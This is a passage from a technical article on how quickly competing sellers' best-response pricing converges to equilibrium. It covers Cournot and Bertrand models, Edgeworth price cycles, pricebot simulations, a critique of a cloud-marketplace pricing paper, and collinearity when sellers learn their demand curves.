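and the gap between two sellers by 1 − λ/2. The gaps always shrink. The common error shrinks only if λ is below 4/(n + 1). Sellers that move halfway therefore converge if there are six of them or fewer, and with 100 sellers λ has to be below about 0.04.

A small λ also slows the closing of the gaps. Convergence is fastest when the two factors are equal in absolute value, which happens at λ = 4/(n + 2), where both have absolute value n/(n + 2). Cutting the error a thousandfold then takes 10 rounds with 2 sellers, 38 with 10 and 349 with 100. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to n, and since every seller moves in every round, the number of individual output changes grows roughly as n².

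Sellers spend nearly all of this time dividing up the market. If λ is 2/(n + 1) and outputs stay positive, the common error disappears in one round, so total output and the market price equal their Nash equilibrium values from then on. Individual outputs take much longer to even out. With 100 such sellers, cutting the gaps between their outputs a thousandfold takes about 700 rounds.

Sellers need to know roughly how many rivals they have to choose λ well, and a poor choice can bring back the two-period cycle or cause a longer one. For example, suppose 20 sellers without costs move halfway to their best response each round, with A = 33, and each starts at an output of 4. Each seller's rivals produce 76 in total, so its best response is zero and it moves to 2. Rivals then produce 38, so the best response is still zero and each seller moves to 1. Now rivals produce 19, the best response is 7,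 and each seller moves halfway from 1 to 7, which is 4. The outputs 4, 2, 1 therefore repeat every three rounds. This is a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' remark that their result on cycles still holds when sellers move only part of the way.

If sellers adjust their quantities continuously, no step is large enough to overshoot. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit McManus and Quandt with showing in 1961 that the equilibrium is then stable for any number of sellers and any adjustment speeds. The Theocharis problem arises because many sellers make large moves based on the same old information.

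### One seller at a time

Sellers can also avoid the problem by taking turns, even if each makes its full best response. The reason is that linear Cournot competition is a potential game. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, define this as a game with one function, the potential, that captures every player's incentives: when a single player changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. For Cournot sellers with unit costs $c_i$, the function is

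$$\Phi = \sum_i (A - c_i)\,q_i - \sum_i q_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} q_i q_j .$$

The potential's slope in $q_i$ is $A - c_i - 2q_i - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j$, which is also the slope of seller i's profit. A seller that best responds therefore moves to the highest potential it can reach by changing only its own output, and if that output changes by δ, the potential rises by δ². The potential can't rise above its single peak, which is at the Nash equilibrium, so the changes in output must shrink toward zero. The peak is the only point where no seller wants to change its output. This works for any order of moves in which every seller keeps getting a turn.

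The argument fails when sellers move simultaneously. With four sellers at zero and A = 20, the potential starts at 0 and has a maximum of 160. If one seller moves to 10, the potential rises to 100, but if all four move to 10 at once, it falls to −200.

If the four sellers instead take turns, starting from zero, they choose 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 in the first round. They choose 5.63, 5.31, 3.91 and 2.58 in the second round, and by the fourth they are close to the equilibrium of 4, at 3.77, 4.24, 4.27 and 3.86. Taking turns also speeds up the linear price game. In the worked duopoly, the error shrinks to 0.16 times its previous size each round, instead of 0.4 times.

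### Fixed rotation and random order

Every order converges, but some take far longer than others. The difference comes from how each move depends on the one before it. Right after a seller has best responded, its output equals the market price minus its unit cost. Substituting this into the next seller's best response shows that, when costs are equal, each move after the first takes a seller to the midpoint between its own old output and the output the previous seller just chose. In the example, the first seller goes from 10 to 5.63 because the fourth has just chosen 1.25.

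In a fixed rotation, the seller that moved last is always the same neighbour. High and low outputs then spread around the circle like heat around a metal ring, and as with heat, the time to even out grows with the square of the distance. To find the exact rate, suppose that errors change by a steady ratio z from one move to the next. The averaging rule then requires $2z^n = z^{n-1} + 1$. A full rotation multiplies the error by $r = z^n$, which satisfies

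$$(2r - 1)^n = r^{\,n-1} .$$

The solution r = 1 can be ignored because it does not correspond to any actual movement of the market. For two sellers, that leaves r = 1/4. For more sellers, some solutions are complex numbers, and the remaining solution with the largest absolute value determines the long-run rate of convergence. That absolute value is 0.354 for three sellers, 0.784 for ten, and about 1 − 4π²/n² when n is large. The number of rounds needed therefore grows like n², and the number of output changes like n³.

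If the next seller to move is drawn at random each time, each change multiplies the expected gap between the potential and its peak by at most 1 − 1/(2n). This bound comes from comparing the average gain from one move with the remaining gap in the worst case, where total output is already right and only its division among sellers is wrong. The number of changes needed grows in proportion to n. Random order is faster in large markets because each seller averages with someone different every time, so a high output doesn't have to pass from seller to seller around a circle.

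The table gives the time needed to cut output errors about a thousandfold, assuming linear demand, equal constant costs and outputs that stay positive. For random order, it gives the number of changes that guarantees a millionfold cut in the expected potential gap, because that gap depends on squared errors.

| Sellers | Partial adjustment, best λ: rounds | Changes | Fixed rotation: rounds | Changes | Random order: changes |
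|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 49 |
| 10 | 38 | 380 | 29 | 290 | 270 |
| 100 | 349 | 34,900 | 1,810 | 181,000 | 2,757 |

Rotation is the best of the three with two sellers and by far the worst with 100. With 100 sellers, it is worse even than simultaneous moves, provided that the simultaneous movers know the right λ.

Results from numerical optimisation support these rates. Coordinate descent minimises a function of many variables by adjusting one at a time, which is what sellers that take turns do to the negative of their potential. Sun and Ye (2016), in *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent*, study functions in which every variable interacts with every other to the same degree c. Cournot competition is the case c = 1/2. Their general bound guarantees that a full rotation leaves at most 1 − 1/(n(n + 1)) of the potential gap. The calculation above gives about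 1 − 8π²/n², which is about eighty times faster but depends on n in the same way. Sun and Ye also prove that rotation can need on the order of n² times as much work as random order, which is the ratio between n³ and n. Their proof uses values of c close to 1, so the rate for Cournot sellers comes from the equation for r rather than from their theorem.

In the example that Sun and Ye analyse, all n! fixed orders are equally slow because the variables are interchangeable, as are sellers with equal costs. *Random Permutations Fix a Worst Case for Cyclic Coordinate Descent* (2016) shows that drawing a new random order before each round removes the slow case, while every seller still moves once per round.

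Sun and Ye found in simulations that rotation usually performs far better than its worst case, except on problems close to their example. Sellers of identical products face such a problem, because they all affect one another equally. The practical effect depends on how their software schedules its updates. Programs that each run at a set minute of the hour form a fixed rotation, while programs that run at irregular times come closer to a random order.

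### Beyond pricing games

In a potential game, the order of moves affects how long players take to reach equilibrium but not whether they reach it. In other games, the order can also determine whether they reach it. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players and two actions each. From the same starting point, players who move in a fixed rotation repeat the same four combinations of actions forever, while players who move in a random order eventually reach the equilibrium.

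To find out how common this is, researchers draw every payoff independently at random. About 63% of large games generated this way have a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises. If there are many players with two actions each, and they switch to their best responses one at a time in random order, they reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one. Amiet and colleagues proved this in 2021, and simulations by Heinrich and colleagues suggest it also holds with more than two actions each, as long as there are at least three players.

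Under a fixed rotation, the share of games that converge shrinks towards zero as players or actions are added. Heinrich and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$\frac{6n\sqrt{\log Q}}{\sqrt{Q}} ,$$

where Q is the number of combinations of rivals' actions that a player can face, taking the player for whom this number is smallest. With 30 players and two actions each, fewer than 5% of games converge. Rotation fails because a player always gives the same answer to the same situation. Once play returns to an earlier combination at the same point in the rotation, everything after it repeats. A random order can break out of such a loop by letting a different player move.

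With two players, the order of moves doesn't affect the outcome, because a player that moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time, so random order only takes twice as long. With three players, Heinrich and colleagues also tried repeating sequences with a random stretch in each repetition. Longer random stretches led to equilibrium more often, but took more steps when they did.

Rotation performs much better in random potential games than in Cournot competition. Heinrich and colleagues cite Durand and Gaujal's finding that a fixed rotation reaches equilibrium in random potential games faster, on average, than any other order. It takes an average of about 1.78 turns per player, regardless of how many actions each has. With 100 players, that is about 178 turns, and players change their actions in only five or six of them. In the worst case, rotation can take $n\,m^{n-1}$ turns with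 n players and m actions each.

Simultaneous moves can also produce the opposite pattern, in which two players usually cycle and larger groups converge. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in random potential games with two players and enough actions, simultaneous best responses almost always end in a two-period cycle. Play reaches the cycle within 16 rounds in 99% of games. In the cycle, each player always chooses its part of an equilibrium, but the two choices belong to different equilibria, and the players swap equilibria every round. With three or more players, their simulations show rapid convergence to equilibrium, with a probability that approaches one as the number of actions grows.

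When all players move simultaneously, play in Cournot's market converges with two sellers but not with four, whereas play in random potential games fails to converge with two players and succeeds with three or more. The difference probably comes from the shape of the payoffs. A random potential has many peaks, since with n players and m actions each, roughly one combination of actions in every n(m − 1) + 1 is an equilibrium, and players soon land on one. Linear Cournot competition has a single peak on a smooth surface, and sellers approach it by ever smaller corrections that can overshoot or spread slowly from one seller to the next. Most pricing models are similarly smooth, so average step counts from random games are a poor guide to how long sellers will take.

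## Undercutting, price steps and price cycles

Best responses in price converge quickly when each seller's sales change gradually with its price. But in Bertrand's market of identical products, a seller that charges a cent less than its rival sells to everyone. A seller's best response is therefore usually to charge just below its rival's price, so the time to reach equilibrium depends on the price step, the smallest amount by which a seller can change its price.

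### Counting the price changes

Suppose n sellers have no costs and all start at a price of 10, the most that any buyer will pay. They take turns changing their prices, in steps of 0.01. The first cuts to 9.99 and takes the whole market, the next cuts to 9.98, and after 999 cuts the lowest price is 0.01. Another cut would bring the price to zero, so the other n − 1 sellers match 0.01 and share the buyers. No seller can then gain by changing its price, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with the price one step above cost.

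If all n sellers move simultaneously, each undercuts the others' previous price, so they reach 9.99 together, then 9.98, and stay tied all the way down. The number of rounds is then the same for any n, and the number of price changes grows in proportion to n.

| Sellers | Taking turns: price changes | Rounds | Simultaneous: price changes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,998 | 999 |
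| 10 | 1,008 | 101 | 9,990 | 999 |
| 100 | 1,098 | 11 | 99,900 | 999 |

Each undercut lowers the price by one fixed step, so dividing the step by ten multiplies the number of cuts by ten. Under own-price dominance, each round of best responses removes a fixed proportion of the remaining error, so ten times the accuracy takes only a few more rounds. Without a smallest step, an undercutting seller would have no best response, because it could always raise a price just below the rival's slightly and still win every buyer. Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan (2014), in *Price Competition, Fluctuations and Welfare Guarantees*, include a smallest step in their model partly for this reason, and point out that practically every trading platform has one.

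### Why prices jump back up

Sellers stay at the lowest price in this example because no other price would earn them more. Francis Edgeworth, who criticised Bertrand's theory in the 1890s, saw that limited capacity changes this. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two sellers that have two units each, and a buyer who values the first two units at 5 each, the third at 3 and the fourth at 1. If the rival charges r, a seller that undercuts sells both its units and earns nearly 2r. It can instead let the buyer take the rival's two units and then sell one of its own for 3, which earns more once r falls below about 1.5. One seller then raises its price to 3, the other raises its price too, and the undercutting begins again. With a price step of 0.5, the same prices recur every eight price changes.

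Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Buyers who are loyal or don't compare prices can also cause it, since a seller can always charge them a high price instead.

### Pricebots

Researchers at IBM simulated such markets in the late 1990s, when the first price-comparison websites appeared. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald describe an online bookseller, Books.com, whose software already checked the prices of Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and set its own price slightly below the lowest. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, expected many sellers to adopt such programs, which they called pricebots. They simulated five sellers, each with a unit cost of 0.5, and 1,000 buyers, each willing to pay up to 1. Three quarters of the buyers chose the cheapest seller and the rest chose a seller at random.

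They compared three pricing rules. Under "myoptimal" pricing, a seller best responds to its rivals' current prices, with a step of 0.002. Under game-theoretic pricing, it draws prices at random from the market's mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing the odds with which it picks each price. No equilibrium with fixed prices exists here. A derivative follower ignores its rivals and keeps moving its price in one direction, in steps of 0.01 to 0.02, until its profit falls, then reverses direction.

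Five best-responding sellers fell into endless price wars. Each could count on 5% of the buyers whatever it charged below 1, while the cheapest seller had 80%. Charging 1 to the 5% is as profitable as charging 0.53125 to the 80%, so prices slid from 1 to about 0.53 and then jumped back. In general, undercutting stops at

$$p^* = c + \frac{w\,(v - c)}{w + (1-w)\,n} ,$$

where c is the unit cost, v the most that buyers will pay and w the share who choose at random. This price is 0.571 with 2 sellers and 0.503 with 50. More sellers therefore make the price wars deeper but hardly longer. The slide takes about 214 cuts with 2 sellers and 248 with 50, and if sellers take turns it shortens from 107 rounds to 5.

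Even with price wars, best-responding sellers earned an average of 0.0515 each per time step, compared with 0.0255 for game-theoretic sellers, who priced randomly. Derivative followers earned 0.0841, close to the 0.10 they would have earned if all had charged 1. Greenwald and Kephart explain that price wars among derivative followers soon broke down because they usually involved only two sellers and depended on the exact order and size of those sellers' moves.

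*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) repeated the exercise with no production costs and with different buyers, a quarter of whom compared two prices. Five best-responding sellers again undercut one another, this time from the monopoly price of 0.5 down to 0.0196. *Price dynamics and quality in information markets* compared five pricing rules and found that the type of buyer mattered more than the rule. All five rules led to the equilibrium when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most produced large price wars when buyers cared mainly about price. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2000) found that even a little lookahead, in which a seller predicts its rivals' next move, could reduce or end the price wars. *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics* (Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro) added Q-learning, a form of reinforcement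 learning, to the three original rules.

### Coarse and fine price steps

When some buyers are loyal, the price step can determine whether an equilibrium exists. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (Wadhwa, Verma and colleagues, 2025) simulates two manufacturers that take turns best responding to each other's price. Each has a loyal base of 8, which shrinks by 0.5 for every unit of price. Of the buyers who leave, 80% still want the product and go to the cheaper manufacturer, or split equally if the prices are the same. Each unit costs 6.2 to make (4.2 for materials and 2 for production), and each manufacturer also pays a fixed cost of 2.

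With price steps of 5 and 0.8, the best responses settled at an equilibrium. With a step of 0.02, they cycled.

This follows from the demand formula. If both manufacturers charge 8, each sells 7.2 units at a margin of 1.8 and earns 12.96 before the fixed cost. With a step of 0.8, the smallest cut is to 7.2, which raises sales to 10.48 but reduces the margin to 1. Profit would fall to 10.48, so neither changes its price. With a step of 0.02, a cut to 7.98 attracts nearly as many extra buyers and barely reduces the margin, so profit rises to about 18.5. The manufacturers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 7.38. A further cut would then earn about 11.9, while charging 11.10 and serving only loyal buyers earns 12.0. One manufacturer therefore raises its price to 11.10, and the cycle of 187 price changes starts again.

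At these costs, any step below about 0.5 rules out an equilibrium. A step of 0.8 leaves only the equilibrium at 8, and a step of 5 allows two, at 10 and 15. Coarse steps can therefore both stabilise prices and keep them high. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that for any cost of materials, sufficiently small steps leave no equilibrium in which both manufacturers operate. In Bertrand's market without loyal buyers, by contrast, a finer step slows convergence but still leads to an equilibrium near cost. Wadhwa and colleagues also caution that their results are extremely sensitive to the set of prices allowed, so the simulated steps are better evidence of the mechanism than of what a one-cent step would do in a particular market.

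### Sellers that look ahead

All these cycles come from sellers that consider only their current profit. Maskin and Tirole (1988) showed in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* that two sellers who plan ahead can also produce cycles in equilibrium. Their sellers take turns setting prices, each price lasts two periods, and each seller bases its choice only on the rival's current price. The products are identical, and the cycles arise without capacity limits or loyal buyers.

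In one example, sales are 1 minus the price, production is free, and prices range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. The sellers undercut each other from 2/3 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and finally 0. At 0 neither earns anything, but each wants the other to raise its price first, because the first to do so loses the next round of sales to its rival. So they randomise. Maskin and Tirole's formula implies that a very patient seller stays at 0 with probability 0.3 and jumps to 5/6 with probability 0.7. Its rival then cuts to 2/3, and the undercutting resumes. Averaged over the cycle, each seller earns about 26% of what a monopolist would. This is close to the minimum, because Maskin and Tirole prove that with patient sellers and small steps, at least one seller must earn nearly a quarter of the monopoly profit or more.

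The same example has another equilibrium in which both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1/2 forever, because each expects a cut to start a price war. Maskin and Tirole show that steady prices and cycles are both possible whenever sellers are patient enough and price steps are small enough. Demand, costs and the price step therefore don't determine whether a market will have steady prices or cycles. Both are equilibria of the repeated game, so neither is convergence to the one-period Nash price.

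*Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices* (Noel, 2004) computed equilibria of this kind for a wider range of markets, including one with three sellers. When sales equalled 20 minus the price and costs were between 0 and 1, the average market price was 8.5 with two sellers and 7.2 with three. Raising the price first is riskier with a third seller because both rivals have to follow. In 13% of attempts, the first seller to raise its price had to wait more than one turn for them, and in another 6% it gave up and returned to the bottom of the cycle.

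Noel also found that tight capacity limits prevent cycles, contrary to Edgeworth's account. Prices cycled when each seller could supply 10 units or more, but settled at 7 when each could supply only 9, because a seller that cannot serve many more buyers gains little from undercutting. Strong product differentiation also prevented cycles. Petrol differs little between stations, and its retail prices cycle as predicted. In Toronto in 2001, stations raised prices by 13% on average in a single jump, then cut them by less than 2% per half-day.

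### Welfare when prices never settle

Prices that never settle aren't necessarily bad for buyers. Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan measure welfare as the total value that buyers place on the units they receive, ignoring payments, which only move money from buyers to sellers. In their example with values of 5, 5, 3 and 1, prices cycle forever, but the buyer always gets three units, worth 13 out of a possible 14.

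For identical products, they prove that once sellers have had enough time to undercut each other, welfare in every period is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ln\!\left(\dfrac{M}{M - m + 1}\right)}$$

of the maximum, where M is the total number of units and m is the number held by the largest seller. In the example this guarantees 77%, compared with the actual 93%. When M is large, the guarantee is about 90% if the largest seller holds a tenth of the supply, 59% if it holds half and 30% if it holds nine tenths. If sellers are unsure what buyers will pay, the last figure drops to 10%.

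The number of rounds needed is at most n times the value of the first unit divided by the price step, which is 20 in the example. Simple undercutting takes fewer rounds as sellers are added, but this limit grows with the number of sellers because it has to cover every starting price and every order of moves.

The guarantee does not hold when products differ. Babaioff and colleagues construct markets with n sellers in which buyers want only a limited number of items. Welfare in these markets is zero in all but a share of periods proportional to 1/n, so the worst case gets worse as sellers are added.

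### Slow convergence with complementary products

Jumps in demand can also delay convergence when buyers need both sellers' products, as makers of brass need both copper and zinc. Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan (2017) study two such sellers in *Selling Complementary Goods*. Demand depends only on the sum of the two prices and takes a limited number of levels. The paper defines W as the highest level of demand divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring levels, so it is large when some price change shifts demand only slightly.

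To see why this matters, suppose buyers take 1 pair of products if the pair costs 1, and about 1.02 pairs if it costs 0.99 or less. W is then 50. Sellers A and B have no costs, start at prices of 0 and take turns:

1. A charges 0.99, which earns slightly more than charging 1.
2. B adds 0.01, which brings the total to 1 and loses the extra 2% of sales.
3. A cuts to 0.98 to win those sales back, because 2% more sales are worth more to it than 0.01 on its price.
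4. B raises its price to 0.02, because doubling its price is worth far more to it than 2% of sales.

A keeps cutting by 0.01 and B keeps raising by 0.01 until they meet near 0.5, after 49 updates each. In general, this construction requires W − 1 updates from each seller, and W can be arbitrarily large. With two levels of demand, W updates each are always enough. With three levels, Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan do not know whether best responses always reach an equilibrium.

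The small jump in demand causes the delay, not the fact that the products are complementary. If sales were 1 minus the total price, each seller's best response would be (1 − p)/2, where p is the other seller's price. This has the same form as the best response of two Cournot sellers, and every round would at least halve the error.

The sellers may also reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose one buyer would pay 2 for the pair and 99 others would each pay 1. If both prices start at 0, A raises its price to 1 and B then does the same, so they sell one pair and earn 1 each. Prices of 0.5 are also an equilibrium, and each seller would earn 50 there. Sellers starting from 0 would reach this better equilibrium if they replaced both prices with their average after every best response, and they would need no more steps than there are levels of demand.

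## A simulated cloud market with 2 to 1,024 sellers

Most of the convergence times so far come from formulas, but Ghasemi, Meybodi and colleagues (2023) measured theirs in *Dynamic Pricing of Applications in Cloud Marketplaces using Game Theory*. They ran the same pricing program in markets of nine sizes, from 2 sellers to 1,024, and counted the iterations each market took to reach a Nash equilibrium. The average rose only from 27 to 140, although the largest market had 512 times as many sellers as the smallest. But the program as they describe it should need fewer iterations as sellers are added, so it is unclear what produced the increase.

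### How the sellers bid

The sellers offer business software, such as customer-management programs, which they run on machines rented from a cloud company. A buyer sends a request to a coordinating body called the Cloud Committee, stating which application it wants, for how long, and the most it will pay. The committee passes the request to every registered seller and collects their offers. The seller with the lowest price wins. The sellers share a database, so each one knows how the others' profits depend on their prices.

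Seller i's price is

$$P_i = \sqrt{\omega_i}\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\sqrt{\omega_i}\bigr)\,(\theta_i + c_i) ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is what the application cost the seller, $c_i$ is the cost of hosting it, and γ is a constant that the committee sets at 0.95. The seller chooses only $\omega_i$, from a short list that depends on the level of service. The list for the cheapest level has five values, from 0.001 to 0.005. If the application cost $65 and hosting costs $295, the seller can therefore charge $11.73, $16.78, $20.74, $24.14 or $27.17.

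The winner's profit is its price minus $\omega_i(\alpha_i c_i + \beta_i \theta_i)$, where the paper calls α and β the "per unit benefits" of the seller's machines and software. The other sellers earn nothing. This formula makes costs very small. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.5, a seller charging $11.73 has a cost of $0.15, although the paper defines $c_i$ as the seller's hosting bill, which is $295. The profits of about $11 in the results are therefore a poor guide to what a real seller would earn.

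In each iteration, or round, every seller picks a value of ω and posts the resulting price. The committee finds the winner, and the program checks whether any seller could earn more by changing only its own price. If none could, the program stops. Otherwise, all the sellers pick again. All the rounds take place before a single sale, while the buyer waits.

### Iterations and running time

In single runs, two sellers reached equilibrium at iteration 17 and ten sellers at iteration 43, although some runs with ten sellers took more than 100 iterations. Ghasemi and colleagues then averaged ten runs at each market size. The last column is their average time divided by their average number of iterations.

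| Sellers | Iterations | Running time (seconds) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 40 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 48 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 80 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 100 | 9.4 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 110 | 20.2 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 120 | 48.5 | 0.40 |
| 524 | 125 | 107.9 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 140 | 276.4 | 1.97 |

Each doubling of the market added about 13 iterations on average. The number of offers grew far more, from 54 to about 143,000.

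Running time grew much faster than the iteration count. The equilibrium check has to consider every seller, and an iteration with 1,024 sellers took about 41 times as long as one with two. When the number of sellers rose 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024, total running time rose 29-fold. The slowest run took 834 seconds on a laptop, so a buyer would have waited nearly 14 minutes for a price.

### Where the sellers end up

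In the equilibrium that the paper reports for ten sellers, every seller chooses an ω of 0.001, the lowest value on any list. Undercutting also leads sellers to this value. The winner charges $11.01 and the others charge between $11.21 and $12.38. The paper describes the example as a request for the top level of service, but the lowest ω at that level is 0.1, which would put the price at about $148 at the example's costs.

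Ghasemi and colleagues state that all ten sellers have the same θ and c, and that their prices differ because α and β differ. But α and β do not appear in the price formula. For the formula to produce these prices, θ + c must range from $338 to $380, and the seller with the lowest total wins. Once every seller is at the bottom of its list, the winner depends only on costs. The average winning price was probably lower with ten sellers ($11.20) than with two ($12.43) because the cheapest of ten sellers usually has lower costs than the cheapest of two. With a shared database, the sellers could have worked out the winner and its price without any iterations.

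The paper claims to prove that the equilibrium is unique, but its ten-seller example has 1,690,981 equilibria. The cheapest seller has to post its lowest price, because a rival would otherwise undercut it. At least one rival has to post its own lowest price too, or the cheapest seller could raise its price to $15.76 and still win. The other eight rivals lose whatever they do, so they can post any of their five prices. The same seller wins at $11.01 in every equilibrium.

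The proof wrongly treats each seller's profit as a concave function, one that never curves upwards. The justification given is that a polynomial can approximate the profit function, that this polynomial can be taken as linear, and that linear functions are concave. But the approximation theorem applies only to continuous functions, and profit here drops to zero as soon as a seller's price passes the lowest rival's. If the lowest rival charges $22, the seller in the example earns $11.58, $16.48 or $20.29 at its three lower prices and nothing at the two higher ones. A concave function can't fall from 20.29 to 0 and then level off. Even concavity would not have been enough, because the theorem by J. B. Rosen that the paper cites guarantees a unique equilibrium only under a stronger condition.

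A second derivation gives a formula for the best response in a two-seller market by setting the slope of the winner's profit to zero and solving for ω. The formula omits the rival's price, although that price determines whether the seller sells anything. It also gives absurd results for the simulated sellers, such as an ω of about 77 and a price of about $29,500 for the seller with α at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The slope is never zero for this seller because a higher ω always raises the winner's profit, so only the rivals' prices limit ω.

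### Why the number of iterations might grow

The number of iterations depends on how sellers pick ω, which the paper describes vaguely. Each seller chooses "randomly", with probabilities "initialized as uniform". The word "initialized" suggests that the probabilities change later, as sellers learn which values win, but the printed algorithm has no step that changes them.

Ghasemi and colleagues do not work out how long the printed rule should take, but the calculation is short. Suppose every seller draws one of the five values afresh in each iteration, with equal probability, and the sellers' costs differ as little as in the ten-seller example. The program stops when the cheapest seller and at least one rival both draw the lowest value. The chance of this in any iteration is

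$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1 - \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^{n-1}\right) .$$

With two sellers the chance is 1 in 25, so the expected wait is 25 iterations, close to the reported 27. The expected wait falls to about 6 iterations with ten sellers and 5 with 1,024, because more sellers make it more likely that some rival has drawn the lowest value. The rule as printed therefore can't explain why the reported wait grows with the number of sellers.

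A stricter check doesn't help. If the program stopped only when every seller had drawn the lowest value, as in the listed equilibrium, it would still need 25 iterations on average with two sellers, but nearly 10 million with ten.

A different rule fits the reported times much better, one in which each seller has a 1 in 19 chance per iteration of finding its final price and then keeps it. The market settles when the last seller finds its price. On average, this would take about 28 iterations with 2 sellers, 88 with 64 and 139 with 1,024, compared with the reported 27, 100 and 140. The fit is worse for 8 and 16 sellers, where the rule predicts 51 and 63 iterations and the paper reports 40 and 48. But with only ten runs per market size, the averages would have a standard error of about 7 iterations, so these gaps could be due to chance.

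The figure of 1 in 19 was chosen to fit the data, and nothing in the paper supports it. Still, the exercise shows that the number of iterations could grow with the logarithm of n even if the sellers did not affect one another, because the slowest of many independent searches takes longer as their number rises. The reported growth may therefore be due more to random search than to price competition. If identical sellers instead chose their best response in each round, they would go from the top of the list to the bottom in four rounds, however many there were.

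### Other simulated markets

Other simulations of price competition also report iteration counts, but none gives a growth rate that can be reliably compared with this one. In *Price Competition in an Oligopoly Market with Multiple IaaS Cloud Providers*, Feng, Li and Li simulated companies that rent out computing power and whose service slows as they attract more work. Two sellers settled within 4 iterations and four sellers within 7. The two markets also differed in capacities, buyers and update rules, so the three extra iterations can't be attributed to the two extra sellers.

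In the market with four sellers, prices start near zero, and the sellers take turns setting their best price given the others' current prices. Feng and colleagues prove that this process always converges. A seller's best price rises when its rivals raise theirs, so prices only go up, and they can't rise forever because buyers will pay only so much. The argument resembles the one for supermodular games.

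The limit matters more here than in those games because, according to the paper's derivation, a seller's profit keeps rising with its price until buyers would rather do the work on their own machines. Competition therefore never stops the increase, and identical sellers end up pricing as monopolists would. The 7 iterations measure how quickly prices reach that limit, which may be why the starting price hardly matters. Lowering the initial price from 10 to 0.00001 only raised the number of iterations from 5 to 8.

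Iteration counts can also vary widely when the number of sellers stays the same. *Incentivizing Spectrum Sharing via Subsidy Regulations* (2014) reports 10,000 runs, with random market conditions, in which two mobile operators best respond to each other in two regions. About 91% of the runs converged within 15 iterations, but nearly 5% took 100 or more. This range with two sellers is about as wide as the whole rise from 2 to 1,024 sellers in the cloud market. In a batch of ten such runs, there is a 38% chance that at least one takes 100 iterations or more, and a single run that long would raise the batch's average by several iterations.

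Some markets may never settle, and programs handle this differently. In *Strategic Bidding and Equilibria in Coupled Gas and Electricity Markets* (2016), electricity producers start from the highest bid allowed and take turns choosing their best bids. If the bids have not converged after a set number of iterations, the program stops and reports a failure. The algorithm Ghasemi and colleagues published has no such limit and would run forever in a market without an equilibrium in fixed prices.

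*Competition of Wireless Providers for Atomic Users* (2010) comes closest to a second test of market size. Each seller has a fixed network capacity and follows a simpler rule than best response. It raises its price when buyers want more capacity than it has and lowers its price when they want less, while buyers adjust their demand to the prices. The study assumes that demand responds strongly enough to price that every seller wants to sell all its capacity. Under this assumption, the prices that balance supply and demand are also the Nash prices.

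Five sellers with 20 to 100 buyers generally needed 200 to 400 iterations to bring supply and demand within 1% of each other. Getting within 0.1% took another 100 to 200, so each iteration removed about 1% to 2% of the remaining gap. Simultaneous best responses in the worked duopoly example remove 60% of the gap per round. The wireless sellers' rule is slower, but each seller needs to know only the demand for its own capacity.

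Convergence time in this market depended on the number of buyers per seller and on how much sellers changed their prices at each step. Large steps made prices oscillate, while small steps made them change slowly. With fewer than four buyers per seller, convergence became sensitive to step size, and prices could swing for a long time before settling. If the number of buyers is fixed, adding sellers eventually pushes the ratio below four, which would happen at 26 sellers in a market with 100 buyers.

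## Learning the demand curve while competing

A seller must know its own demand curve to best respond, and most real sellers don't. They can see rivals' prices and their own sales, but not rivals' sales. No seller can therefore compute the Nash prices in advance, since those depend on everyone's demand. But a seller that learns its own demand curve can still best respond, which is all it needs to do for the market to reach equilibrium. It also has more information than a seller that learns from profit alone. However, when sellers price well, the resulting data can't be used to learn their demand curves.

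### Why best responses hide the demand curve

In the worked duopoly, each seller sells 12 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price. Suppose A doesn't know these numbers and studies a record in which both sellers started at 0 and best responded, so that both prices went to 6, 8.4, 9.36 and on towards 10. The two prices were equal in every period, so A's sales were always 12 − 0.2 × the common price. A can learn the 0.2 from this record, but it can't separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its rival's. An own-price effect of −β and a rival-price effect of β − 0.2 fit the record equally well for any β.

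If both sellers believed the same β and best responded, their prices would settle at 12/(β + 0.2). This is 10 for the true value of 1, but 17.1 for 0.5 and 5.5 for 2. If A attributed the whole change in demand to its own price, as demand models that omit rivals do, it would charge 30, the price that maximizes joint profit. More data of the same kind would not help the sellers find the true β.

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It can arise even when the sellers are not identical. *LEGO* points out that with linear demand a best response is a constant plus a weighted sum of rivals' prices, so as a seller gets better at best responding, its price gives rivals less information beyond what their own prices already provide. Sellers who respond to last period's prices can avoid exact collinearity while prices are still changing, if they start at different prices. But after eight rounds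 in the duopoly both prices are within 0.01 of 10, and random fluctuations in sales would hide the effect of the little price variation that remains.

Sellers also have to vary their prices on purpose to learn demand. If a seller just re-estimates its demand every period and charges whatever price looks best, it can stop trying the prices that would correct its estimates. *LEGO* cites proofs that even a monopolist with two unknown parameters can get stuck at a wrong price this way.

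### Random prices, a fit, then small steps

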